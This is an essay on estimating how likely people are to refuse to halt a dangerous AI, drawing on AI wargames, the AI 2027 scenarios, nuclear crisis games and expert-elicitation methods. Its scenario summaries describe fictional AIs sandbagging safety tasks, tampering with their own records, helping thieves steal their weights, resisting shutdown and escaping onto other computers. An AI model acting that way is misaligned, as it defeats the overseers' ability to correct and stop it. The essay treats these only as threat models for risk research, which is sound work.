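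Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, which put preserving itself ahead of doing what was right for humanity. He points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably make better plans. Halts are therefore likely to work more often in the game than against a real superintelligence, which makes the game a poor guide to inability to halt an AI. We could still learn something from it about refusal to halt one, provided the players believe a halt would work.

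The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published a count of how its games end, so the evidence consists of players' accounts of individual games. Three of these games ended very differently from one another.

The same person played in two of them. In the first, the humans won easily. The instructions made the US government much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player thought a real one would be. The US led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because it expected to lose the race otherwise.

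In the second game, China's government was the worried and competent one. The other players acted as they expected the real organisations would. China could put all its effort into safety and catching up, but it had less computing power than the United States and nothing to offer an opponent that was ahead and unconcerned. The leading American side did not pause, and the AIs won easily.

Two games can't establish how much the instructions mattered, especially as other things may have differed between them. But the first game is hardly evidence that an American president would agree to a pause, since the instructions had already made that president want one. It is better evidence that China might accept a pause if the United States proposed one. The chance that China would accept such a proposal is separate from the chance that the United States would make it.

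The second game isn't a clear case of refusal either. The American companies' safety tests mainly looked for blatant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided, so the players who kept going had reason to worry but no test result showing that the AI was dangerous.

The third game took place in Washington, with former government officials and well-known AI experts among the players. The AI went rogue openly. The players agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players thought this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

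These players accepted a halt and still lost. If no halt would have worked by the time they were warned, the game is a case of inability. If they could have stopped the AI in the first week but spent that week arguing, it is partly a case of refusal by delay. Recording only whether the humans won would group this game, in which the players unplugged everything, with the second game, in which the leading side carried on.

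The participant who described the Washington game also noted that by switching everything off, the players had lost the AI systems that might have helped them fight the one that escaped. Some of RAND's players wanted to keep AI development going for a similar reason. Officials in a real crisis could use this argument to refuse a complete shutdown, and they might be right.

### AI 2027 and its committee vote

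*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read account of people refusing to stop an AI, is a story that describes the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month and then splits into two endings. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wanted to predict the future as accurately as they could and chose 2027 because it was the single year they thought most likely, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

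In September 2027 an invented American company, OpenBrain, is using a model called Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its staff notice that when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if the model had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, but these tools sometimes raise false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model, but a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

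After the story leaks to the *New York Times*, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but the model keeps working against the company.

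In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain explicitly refuses to shut Agent-4 down and then takes only a token safety measure, because it doubts the evidence against Agent-4 and faces competition. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

AI 2027 presents its first ending, "race", as the most plausible continuation. For the second ending, "slowdown", the authors returned to the same point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they consider refusal more plausible than a halt at this point. That ranking would fit a refusal probability of 55% as well as one of 95%. The 6–4 vote doesn't mean that the committee would refuse 60% of the time, because it only describes how divided the committee is in one version of events.

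The halt also may not have been feasible. Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it might have prepared for a shutdown. One reader suggested that it could have planted a hidden way back into the company's network, or let a competitor steal a copy of it. One author replied that none of this had happened in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Kokotajlo has since called it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". If a real Agent-4 would have escaped whichever way the committee voted, the 6–4 decision mattered less than the story implies.

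### The version with more competitors

The two main changes in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) are that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

People in this version stop AI systems more often. When a rival's model makes a software change that kills four hospital patients, the rival immediately takes the model off the market. After the warnings about Agent-4 become public, the president orders Agent-4 and a competing model to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House still judges that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, so the president orders OpenBrain to terminate it.

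The order comes too late because Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy. The Chinese company also freezes its copies but keeps the files, and Agent-4 escapes to other computers before that shutdown is complete. It later spreads across the internet and offers its services to foreign governments, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. By this point, governments are deciding separately whether to run the same model. The United States has halted it, while countries that fear American dominance have a reason to keep it running.

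More competition could make people less willing to stop, but the story makes a reasonable case that it could also make them more willing. In the story, competition leads companies to release powerful models sooner, the public sees what the models can do, and the hospital deaths make politicians readier to act. But the story also assumes a somewhat more competent US government than *AI 2027* did, and its author chose not to put much weight on the pressure of the race. We therefore can't infer from the president's order what difference the extra competitors made.

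The story ends with a treaty under which countries temporarily shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. In a comment published with the story, Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, but that similar things happen "quite often" in the group's exercises. It would be useful to know how often, and how many of those games began with instructions that favoured a treaty.

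### Why a detailed story can mislead

Each detail an author adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, because every detail has to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the previous ones. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Readers often find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 they asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations could have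 happened with or without an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the break, which made the break seem more likely.

Somebody who reads a story about a committee, a leaked memo and a competitor two months behind may go from doubting that officials would keep a dangerous AI running to thinking it almost inevitable, without learning anything about how real officials behave. According to The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, called the scenario *AI 2027* "scary and vivid". Both qualities make a scenario easier to remember than a table of probabilities.

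Refusal may be likely even if this particular story is unlikely. A board might refuse because of a competitor, a large customer, a false reassurance or an argument about who has the authority to decide. The probability of refusal is the combined probability of all such routes, including those nobody has written about. A good scenario makes one route easy to see, and readers may forget the others.

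A famous story can also change how people act in the situation it describes. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. An official who remembers the 6–4 vote might be more willing to stop a suspicious model. Players who know the story might re-enact it in an exercise, so organisers who want to measure refusal should at least ask them whether they have read it.

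### A slowdown with a probability attached

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5–20%.

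The remaining 80–95% is not the chance of refusal, because the plan is a verified international agreement lasting many years, and it could fail to happen even if nobody refused a feasible halt. For example, governments might never receive a convincing warning, or might stop a dangerous model without agreeing to anything else. The authors' estimate comes from their judgement about politics and not from the scenario itself, though writing the scenario may have helped them think about it.

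In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He argues that the United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites. His objection applies equally to the game in which the US government was worried from the start. The scenario and the game can help people work out what a pause would involve, but they can't show that a government would choose one.

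### Turning a scenario into questions

Many people who write scenarios don't intend them as forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* recommends using them to test policies against a range of futures. Scenarios help someone estimate refusal mainly by forcing the author to decide who meets, what those people know and what they fear losing.

The committee scene in *AI 2027* could become a question like this one:

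*A committee of ten company leaders and government officials learns that an AI model may be sabotaging safety research. Two kinds of test support the suspicion, but both could be wrong. A foreign competitor is two months behind. Engineers have shown that they can stop the model within an hour. What is the probability that the committee stops all internal use of it within 14 days?*

The 14-day deadline prevents the committee from avoiding the question by ordering another study. The words "all internal use" rule out a token measure, and the engineers' test removes the original story's uncertainty about whether a halt is feasible. The answer is the probability of a halt, so subtracting it from 100% gives the probability that the committee refuses to begin one on time. Estimating the chance that the committee restarts the model before anyone has fixed it would require another question.

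Researchers can then change one circumstance at a time. They could put the competitor a year behind, make the government alone responsible, or say that three independent laboratories have confirmed the sabotage. Other variations could draw on the sequel, with an AI that has recently caused several deaths, or on Intelligence Rising, with a competitor that has promised to stop but might be cheating. If people's answers hardly change when the competitor is a year behind, the race may matter less to them than the stories suggest.

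## What a count of wargame results can show

Organisers could turn the committee scene in *AI 2027* into a game and run it with twenty groups. If six groups refused to shut down the suspicious model, the refusal rate would be 30%. That figure estimates how often similar groups would refuse in the same game. To apply it to a real committee, we would also have to judge how closely the players resemble real officials and how much having nothing at stake affected the players' decisions.

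Nobody appears to have run the same AI shutdown scenario often enough to produce a useful count. Researchers have done this for nuclear crises, where a small group with authority must also decide whether to take a drastic step. The parallel is flawed in one important way, because the drastic step is the attack in a nuclear crisis but the shutdown in an AI crisis. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) observes that wargames strongly bias players towards action. That bias would make nuclear attacks look too common and refusals to shut down an AI look too rare.

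### Games for teaching, exploring and testing

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes games for teaching, exploring a problem and analysis. Only games for analysis are designed to produce results that can be counted.

The organiser of a teaching game usually has a lesson in mind. Tecott (2022) notes in *Article Review 157* that someone who wants students to worry more about nuclear escalation may design a game very differently from someone who wants to measure it. The umpires, who decide what each move leads to, often work in a hurry and sometimes steer the game toward the outcome they want. If an umpire punishes every team that leaves a dangerous AI running, players will learn by the second turn that they are supposed to stop it.

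Organisers run exploratory games, such as RAND's Day After exercises, to find out what players would need to know or be able to do. Goldblum and Reddie warn that people often treat such games as if they answered a specific question, although a game played once shows only one possible future. Repeating the game doesn't help much if the organisers change it between runs, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency.

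An analytical or experimental wargame compares groups that play different versions. Half the groups might face a rival two months behind and the other half no rival at all, with everything else the same. According to *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022), organisers need to assign players to the versions at random, so that the cautious ones don't all end up in the same version. They also need to run each version many times, record what players do as completely as they can, and avoid hinting at the result they expect.

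Few games meet this standard. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lacked adequate statistics, controls or checks for bias. The main reason is that every run takes several people several hours. Some researchers now use language models as players instead.

### Restraint in declassified nuclear games

During the Cold War, senior American officials took part in many wargames in which a crisis could become a nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the records of 26 games held between 1958 and 1972 to study why players decided not to launch nuclear attacks. The records are unusually good for this purpose because players explained their decisions in long discussions afterwards. Much of this debate is now public because government censors worried more about weapons details than about what players had said.

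Pauly looked for five kinds of reason in the records. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the totals:

| Reason for restraint | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Little military use for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethical objections | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Players could give several reasons in a single game. Fear of retaliation was the only reason recorded in five games, so it may be enough on its own to prevent an attack. There is no such evidence for reputation or ethics, because players always gave them alongside another reason. Unlike counting refusals, recording players' reasons in an AI game could show whether they kept a model running because they doubted the warning or because they feared a rival.

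Ludvik praises the study but doubts how much it can prove. Even the online appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If that scenario had Soviet troops suppressing an uprising in Poland while NATO watched, as happened in Hungary in 1956, it would hardly be surprising that nobody launched a nuclear weapon. Counting that game as evidence of restraint would be like counting a group as willing to stop an AI when the group had no reason to keep the AI running.

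Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game, players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited conflict and that nobody could assure them a nuclear attack would not escalate. Pauly coded this as fear of retaliation, but Ludvik thinks it could also count as lack of military use. Refusals of a shutdown would be at least as hard to classify. A director who asks for one more audit because a competitor is close behind gives two reasons at once, and may not be refusing at all.

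The result also depends on which games are counted. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a declassified game, played two years after Pauly's period ends, in which the United States used nuclear weapons to save Iran from a Soviet invasion. One game wouldn't overturn a pattern found in 26, but historians can only sample the records that survived and that the government chose to release.

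Letchford and colleagues raise the more basic problem that organisers almost never repeated these games with the same scenario and starting conditions, so researchers can't validly test whether differences between the games' results are due to chance. If 26 groups had faced the same crisis and none had launched an attack, we could estimate the rate of attack for that crisis. Because the crises differed, the result is an average across those the Pentagon was worried about.

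The players' behaviour is still worth taking seriously, partly because some of them, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, also took part in real crises in which nuclear war was possible. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton said it showed how realistic his recent wargames had been. Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If the same is true of AI wargames, a refusal rate from student players could be much too high or much too low, because a cautious official might stop a suspicious model sooner than a student would, or might hesitate longer before disrupting the economy.

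### A crisis game with 115 teams

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, unlike the Cold War organisers, ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. The game was the International Crisis Wargame. The players came from 11 places, including military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and some joined online. Just over half described themselves as senior professionals.

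Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country with nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a disputed region and declares that it now rules the region. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from the same list of 16 actions. Playing both scenarios took about three hours.

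The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had secret access to the neighbour's nuclear command network, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching. Others learned that the neighbour had such access to their own network. A third group of teams were in both situations, and a fourth were in neither.

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. The difference between conditions was more revealing:

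| Condition | Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Could disable the neighbour's network | 21% |
| Could disable it, but their own was also vulnerable | 11% |
| Own network vulnerable | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

In the game, having a vulnerable network mostly made players more cautious, although many strategists had feared that a country in that position would strike first, before it lost the ability to strike. The teams that became aggressive were those that could disable the enemy's network, apparently because they trusted the cyberattack more than their briefing justified. Similarly, a board that trusts its AI monitoring tools too much might keep a suspicious model running when a less confident board would stop it.

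A count of nuclear launches also misses some dangerous decisions. Many teams with a vulnerable network chose to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. These teams count as restrained unless they also attacked. In an AI game, a team could likewise vote for a halt but give the model control of the company's backup systems, which might make the next halt impossible.

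The researchers kept the game simple so that they could compare teams. Each team made one move per scenario, there was no opponent, and the second scenario was the same whatever a team had done in the first. This kept umpires from steering the result, but players never saw the consequences of their plans. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams given no way into the neighbour's network included one in their plans anyway, which makes it harder to compare them with the teams that had access.

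### The same question, very different rates

Two other nuclear games show how much a rate depends on the game's design. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that Cancian and his colleagues ran 15 times. People from the US national security community played both sides. The team playing China used nuclear weapons in seven runs, mostly when its invasion was failing.

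The other game, SIGNAL, is an online contest between three invented countries, two of which have nuclear weapons. Players score points for building towns, collecting resources and keeping their territory. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games. The players came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and elsewhere. In half the games the nuclear powers had only large nuclear weapons, and in the other half they also had smaller, more precise ones. Their statistical model implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games with only large ones.

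| Game | Runs | How often players used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| International Crisis Wargame, first scenario | 115 | 0% |
| International Crisis Wargame, second scenario | Fewer than 115 | 9% |
| Taiwan game (China only) | 15 | 47% |
| SIGNAL, large weapons only | 209 | 73% |

Each of these figures, which range from 0% to 73%, is the rate of nuclear use for one set of players, one scenario and one set of rules. They can't all be the probability that people use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The SIGNAL players were trying to win on points. The Taiwan players played military commanders, which left out most of the politics. Cancian says the frequency in his games did not reflect the probability in a real war, since political leaders might hold their commanders back.

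Players may also act differently when they know which round is the last. SIGNAL players knew that the game ended after the fifth round, so nobody could retaliate against an attack in that round. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, the implied rate in the games with only large weapons fell from 73% to about 61%. The final choice in Intelligence Rising, the AI race game, has the same weakness. An organiser who wants a realistic refusal rate should therefore not tell players which turn is the last.

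### How many runs are enough

Even with a perfect design, a few runs say very little about a rate. Suppose four groups are each told that an AI model is dangerous and that they can stop it, and all four do. If the true refusal probability is p, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − p)⁴. Statisticians usually keep a value of p in the running unless it would make the result very unlikely, say less than 5%. The largest value that survives is

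p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four unanimous groups are therefore consistent with a world in which half of all such groups would refuse. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

| Runs without a single refusal | Largest plausible refusal probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When some groups refuse and others don't, the usual formula for the number of runs is

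n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a rate of about 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 81 runs. Halving the margin to five points takes about 323 runs, which is more than most organisers can manage.

The Taiwan result, seven runs in 15, is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 70%, even for that game and those players. Each condition of the International Crisis Wargame leaves similar uncertainty. If 28 teams played each one, the 21% figure represents about six teams, and the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 40%. The two zeros would each be compatible with a true rate of up to 10%.

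Comparisons can be more reliable than the rates themselves. On the same assumption, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine were among the 56 that could disable the enemy's network. If that ability had made no difference, the chance of all nine being in that group would have been about one in 700. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because with such small numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time.

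More runs reduce chance error, but they can't correct a biased design. If 40 independent teams had reached the final decision in Intelligence Rising and all had deployed, the refusal rate in the game would almost certainly be above 92%, but it would still describe decisions made on the last turn of a game.

### Why ten players in a room are not ten observations

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, meaning that one result does not affect another. Ten players in the same room are not independent, because they hear the same briefing, listen to the same confident senior player and often agree by the end. Counting their final votes as ten separate pieces of evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

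The correction is known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people in each group, and r measures how much more alike two people in the same group are than two people from different groups. If r is 0, each player counts as one independent person, and if r is 1, everyone in a group always agrees, so ten players count as one. With ten players and an r of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so each group counts as about two independent people. Forty players in four such groups would count as about seven.

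Reddie and Goldblum first analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, then 850 individual players with nuclear weapons, two from each game. Both analyses gave the same estimate for the effect of smaller weapons on nuclear use, but the margin of error was smaller by a factor of √2 in the analysis of players. Entering every game twice would shrink the margin by the same factor. The second analysis was more precise only because it counted each result again, which added no new information about how people behave.

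Teams at the same event can also resemble one another. The 115 teams in the International Crisis Wargame played at 12 events, and an event for naval officers will draw different people from one for business students. With about ten teams per event, even an r of 0.05 would mean that the 115 teams provide only about as much information as 80 independent ones. Randomly assigning teams to conditions within each event removes much of this problem from comparisons between conditions, because each condition then includes both naval officers and business students.

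Private votes before the discussion are more independent, so they give more information about individuals, but they don't directly show what the group will do. Suppose each of five directors has a 40% chance of opposing a halt and they decide separately. The board refuses about 32% of the time if a majority can order a halt, and about 92% of the time if a halt requires a unanimous vote. Discussion can also change the outcome. One player who played the head of government in the International Crisis Wargame wanted to use nuclear weapons and reported being "overruled and impeached".

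### An experiment that would measure refusal

Organisers could base most of a suitable experiment's structure on the International Crisis Wargame. The Hoover Institution publishes that game's role handbooks, response plan and surveys.

Groups of five would play the board of an AI company. A model may be sabotaging the tests meant to catch its errors, and if it is, leaving it running will cause $20 billion of damage. Engineers have just shown that they can stop every copy within an hour, so the halt is feasible. Three things vary, and the organisers assign each one at random:

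| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the warning | A single monitor has flagged the model, and its record implies a 15% chance of sabotage | Three laboratories have reproduced the sabotage, and the chance is 90% |
| Cost of stopping | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Rival | None within a year | One is two months behind |

This makes eight combinations. By the halting rule, the chance of sabotage must exceed 5% to justify the cheap halt and 25% to justify the expensive one, so refusal is defensible only when the warning is weak and the halt is expensive. The experiment could therefore separate groups that weigh the evidence from groups that would refuse regardless of it. The stated cost should already include any business lost to the rival. Otherwise adding a rival would also make the halt more expensive, and nobody could tell whether the rival's presence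 or the higher cost had changed the players' minds.

The session would start with a briefing and a few questions to check that players had understood it. Each player would vote privately before the group discussed the problem. The group would then write down its decision, choosing from a list that includes a full halt and several weaker measures. In a second turn, customers complain and the engineers still haven't repaired the model, so a group that stopped it has to decide whether to switch it back on. Players would finish with another private vote. Voting early may make people defend their first opinion, so half the groups could skip the first vote to test for this effect.

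The organisers would publish the rules for counting refusals before the first run. For example, a group carries out the halt if it stops all use of the model within 14 days and keeps it off until the repair is complete. Every other outcome is a refusal, and coders would record whether it was an explicit no, a postponement, a token measure or an early restart. Two people who don't know which version a group played should code each decision separately. That would reduce disputes like Ludvik's over Pauly's categories, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a repair.

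Advertising also affects who plays a wargame and what they expect. Schneider and colleagues generally described their game only as an international crisis, so that players would not arrive expecting to use cyberattacks. An event called "Would you shut down a rogue AI?" would attract people who had already decided on their answer.

If a rival raised the refusal rate from 20% to 40%, the organisers would need about 80 groups with a rival and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 160 groups could also be used to compare weak with strong warnings and cheap with expensive halts. They would include 800 people, more than the International Crisis Wargame had. Each of the eight combinations would have only 20 groups, so even a combination with no refusals could have a true refusal rate of up to 14%. Finding out whether a rival matters more when the warning is weak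 would take roughly four times as many groups. A smaller study would do better to leave out the cost or the rival than to test all three factors with too few groups.

### What carries over when nothing is at stake

The players in this experiment would not lose $5 billion or face angry investors, and nobody would be hurt if they left the model running. Tecott thinks designers can try to make players feel the consequences of their choices, but that it is still a leap to assume players will behave like policymakers under extreme stress.

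Defenders of wargames reply that people become more absorbed in a game than in a questionnaire. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that this is one of the method's main strengths. Schneider and colleagues found some evidence for it when 97.5% of players in an online version of their game correctly answered questions checking that they understood the scenario, compared with 73% of people who read the same material in a survey. This shows that players were paying attention, but not that they would make the same choice with real cities at risk.

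*Politically Unthinkable* (2024) argues that nuclear weapons are used in scenarios, though not in practice since 1945, because scenario writers leave out the political difficulties of using them. An AI game could also leave out political difficulties, but these would often be difficulties of shutting the AI down, such as lawsuits from customers or a minister who has praised the company in public. Leaving those out would make refusal look too rare.

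A more promising reply is that the comparison between versions may hold even if the rates don't. If the lack of consequences makes every group more willing to stop the model, the difference between groups with and without a rival still shows whether rivals matter. But the size of that difference may change. Suppose a rival raises refusal from 20% to 40% in the game, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7. If real boards without a rival refused only 5% of the time, the same multiplication would raise their rate to about 12%. The rival would still make refusal more likely, but by about seven points instead of 20.

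A clear effect in one setting can nearly disappear in another. Reddie and Goldblum gave 208 people a survey based on the same kind of crisis as the game SIGNAL. In the survey, having smaller nuclear weapons raised the share who recommended a nuclear attack from 33% to 64%. In the game, the rate was about 73% with or without them. The gap between the two results is too large to attribute to chance. Neither setting is a real crisis, so we can't tell which is closer to what people would do in one.

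Some differences found in the games should carry over to real decisions better than others. Players can respond to the strength of a warning much as they would at work, because that mainly requires judging evidence. The cost of stopping is harder to imitate, since a player can give up $5 billion of imaginary money without feeling the loss. The experiment would therefore probably underestimate how much cost affects refusal. Organisers could check by giving players in half the groups a cash bonus that shrinks if they order a halt. If the cost of stopping made a much bigger difference in those groups, organisers would know that the imaginary money had been too easy to give up.

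## Asking experts for a probability

An experiment with 160 groups would need 800 players, while a panel of ten experts needs a facilitator and a few weeks. The experts can also consider things that a game leaves out, such as investors who might sue. But they are estimating what other people would decide, whereas a game records what its players did decide, and nobody has watched many boards or governments choose whether to halt a dangerous AI. Structured expert elicitation can't supply that experience, but it can stop a badly worded question or a forceful colleague from distorting the experts' judgement.

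### From first guess to group estimate

Researchers in fields from ecology to political science use the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested it by asking 76 people to predict 14 measurements from Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, before the results were known.

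The protocol counts anyone who knows enough to understand the questions as an expert, so the researchers looked for panelists through a conference, their own contacts and recommendations. They invited 305 people and randomly divided the 76 who answered into eight groups.

They also had to word the questions so that somebody could later check the answers. The agencies that collect the reef data reviewed the wording beforehand, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous.

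Participants then made their first estimates privately. For each measurement, they gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. This is the four-step question. People choose different levels of confidence, so the researchers rescaled every interval to 80%:

new lower limit = b − (b − l) × 80/m

Here b is the best guess, l is the original lower limit and m is the stated confidence in per cent. The upper limit is rescaled the same way. If someone expects 10 hot days, with limits of 8 and 14 and 50% confidence, the rescaled interval runs from about 7 to 16. Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level and somebody else does the rescaling.

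Next, participants saw their group's estimates, under code names, and the reasons people had given. The facilitator asked those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, and circulated comments by email for ten days. One participant corrected a predicted starfish density from 60 to 0.6, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Everyone still taking part then privately gave a second estimate or confirmed the first, and the researchers averaged the final estimates within each group.

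In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% intervals typically contained the true value for 69% of the measurements before the discussion and 77% afterwards. Only 13 of the 14 measurements could be checked, so this is an improvement of about one measurement. Every group discussed its estimates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion rather than from being asked twice.

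### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a paper from 1963. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and after each round they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons. Organisers often hope the answers will converge. IDEA adds a discussion and doesn't ask the group to agree. Not requiring agreement suits questions about refusal, because a disagreement between a company engineer and a former minister may be more informative than a figure both can accept.

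Some experts are better than others, so Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights them by their performance on test questions. Experts answer these alongside the real questions, and the organisers already know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Experts get more weight if the truth falls below their values about as often as they predicted and if their ranges are narrow. Those who do badly can receive a weight of zero, so the final answer may come from only two or three members of a panel of ten.

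| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries over several rounds | Anonymous estimates, then a discussion | Not required |
| Treatment of disagreement | Organisers often seek consensus | Experts may continue to disagree | Better-scoring experts count for more |
| Usual way of combining answers | Mean or median | Mean | Mean weighted by test scores |

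Organisers can mix these methods, for example by adding test questions to IDEA. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which weighting by test scores improved the group's judgements. But Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that the evidence for these weights comes from questions about quantities. Reliably scoring someone's probabilities takes many more test questions.

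Suppose an expert gives each of ten events a 20% chance. If she is right, about two will happen. If the true chance is 40%, there is still a 17% chance that two or fewer will happen. With only ten questions, we could therefore easily fail to notice that an expert's probabilities are half what they should be.

Test questions about refusal would also be hard to find, because there are too few relevant decisions to score a panel on them alone. In May 2026, for example, organisers could have asked a panel whether the US government would order any developer to restrict a released model before July. They could have scored the answers within weeks, because by Perez's account the order to Anthropic came on June 12, three days after the models' public release.

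### Combining three opinions

The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose three experts put the probability that a board refuses a feasible halt at 5%, 20% and 60%. Their arithmetic mean is about 28%.

The alternative is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The three answers become −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, with a mean of −1.31. Converting this back gives

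p = 1/(1 + e^1.31) ≈ 21%

A third approach, called extremising, moves the average further from 50%, because averaging the answers of several well-calibrated experts tends to produce a figure that is too close to 50%. The table shows the result of each rule, and how it changes if the most confident expert says 0.1% instead of 5%. The extremising results use the strength that Hanea and colleagues chose for one of their sets of predictions.

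| Rule | 5%, 20% and 60% | 0.1%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Mean log-odds | 21% | 7% |
| Extremised mean | 5% | 3% |

Hanea and colleagues compared up to 21 rules for combining predictions on three sets of predictions whose outcomes they knew. The extremised mean was among the best on most measures and the arithmetic mean was often among the worst, though the differences were small. But they had tuned the extremising to those outcomes, and the average prediction was already on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the events. Nobody knows whether a panel asked about refusal would do as well. If most boards would refuse, extremising 28% to 5% would make a poor estimate much worse.

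For this question the arithmetic mean is probably the safest choice. It gives the right probability if one of the three experts is right about boards and we have no idea which. Averaging log-odds lets one very confident expert dominate the result, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that only one board in a thousand would refuse. Organisers should choose the rule for combining answers before they see them, and publish every answer so that readers can try other rules.

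### How SaferAI uses expert panels

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on measuring AI risks, uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a cyberattack into parameters, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. The researchers first estimate these without AI. A panel then estimates how the parameters would change if the attackers had a language model of a given ability.

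To define ability, the researchers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a standard test of AI systems. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve, meaning that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group using that model is to develop a particular type of malware. Their answers map ability to risk, so the researchers can use a new model's test score to estimate its risk.

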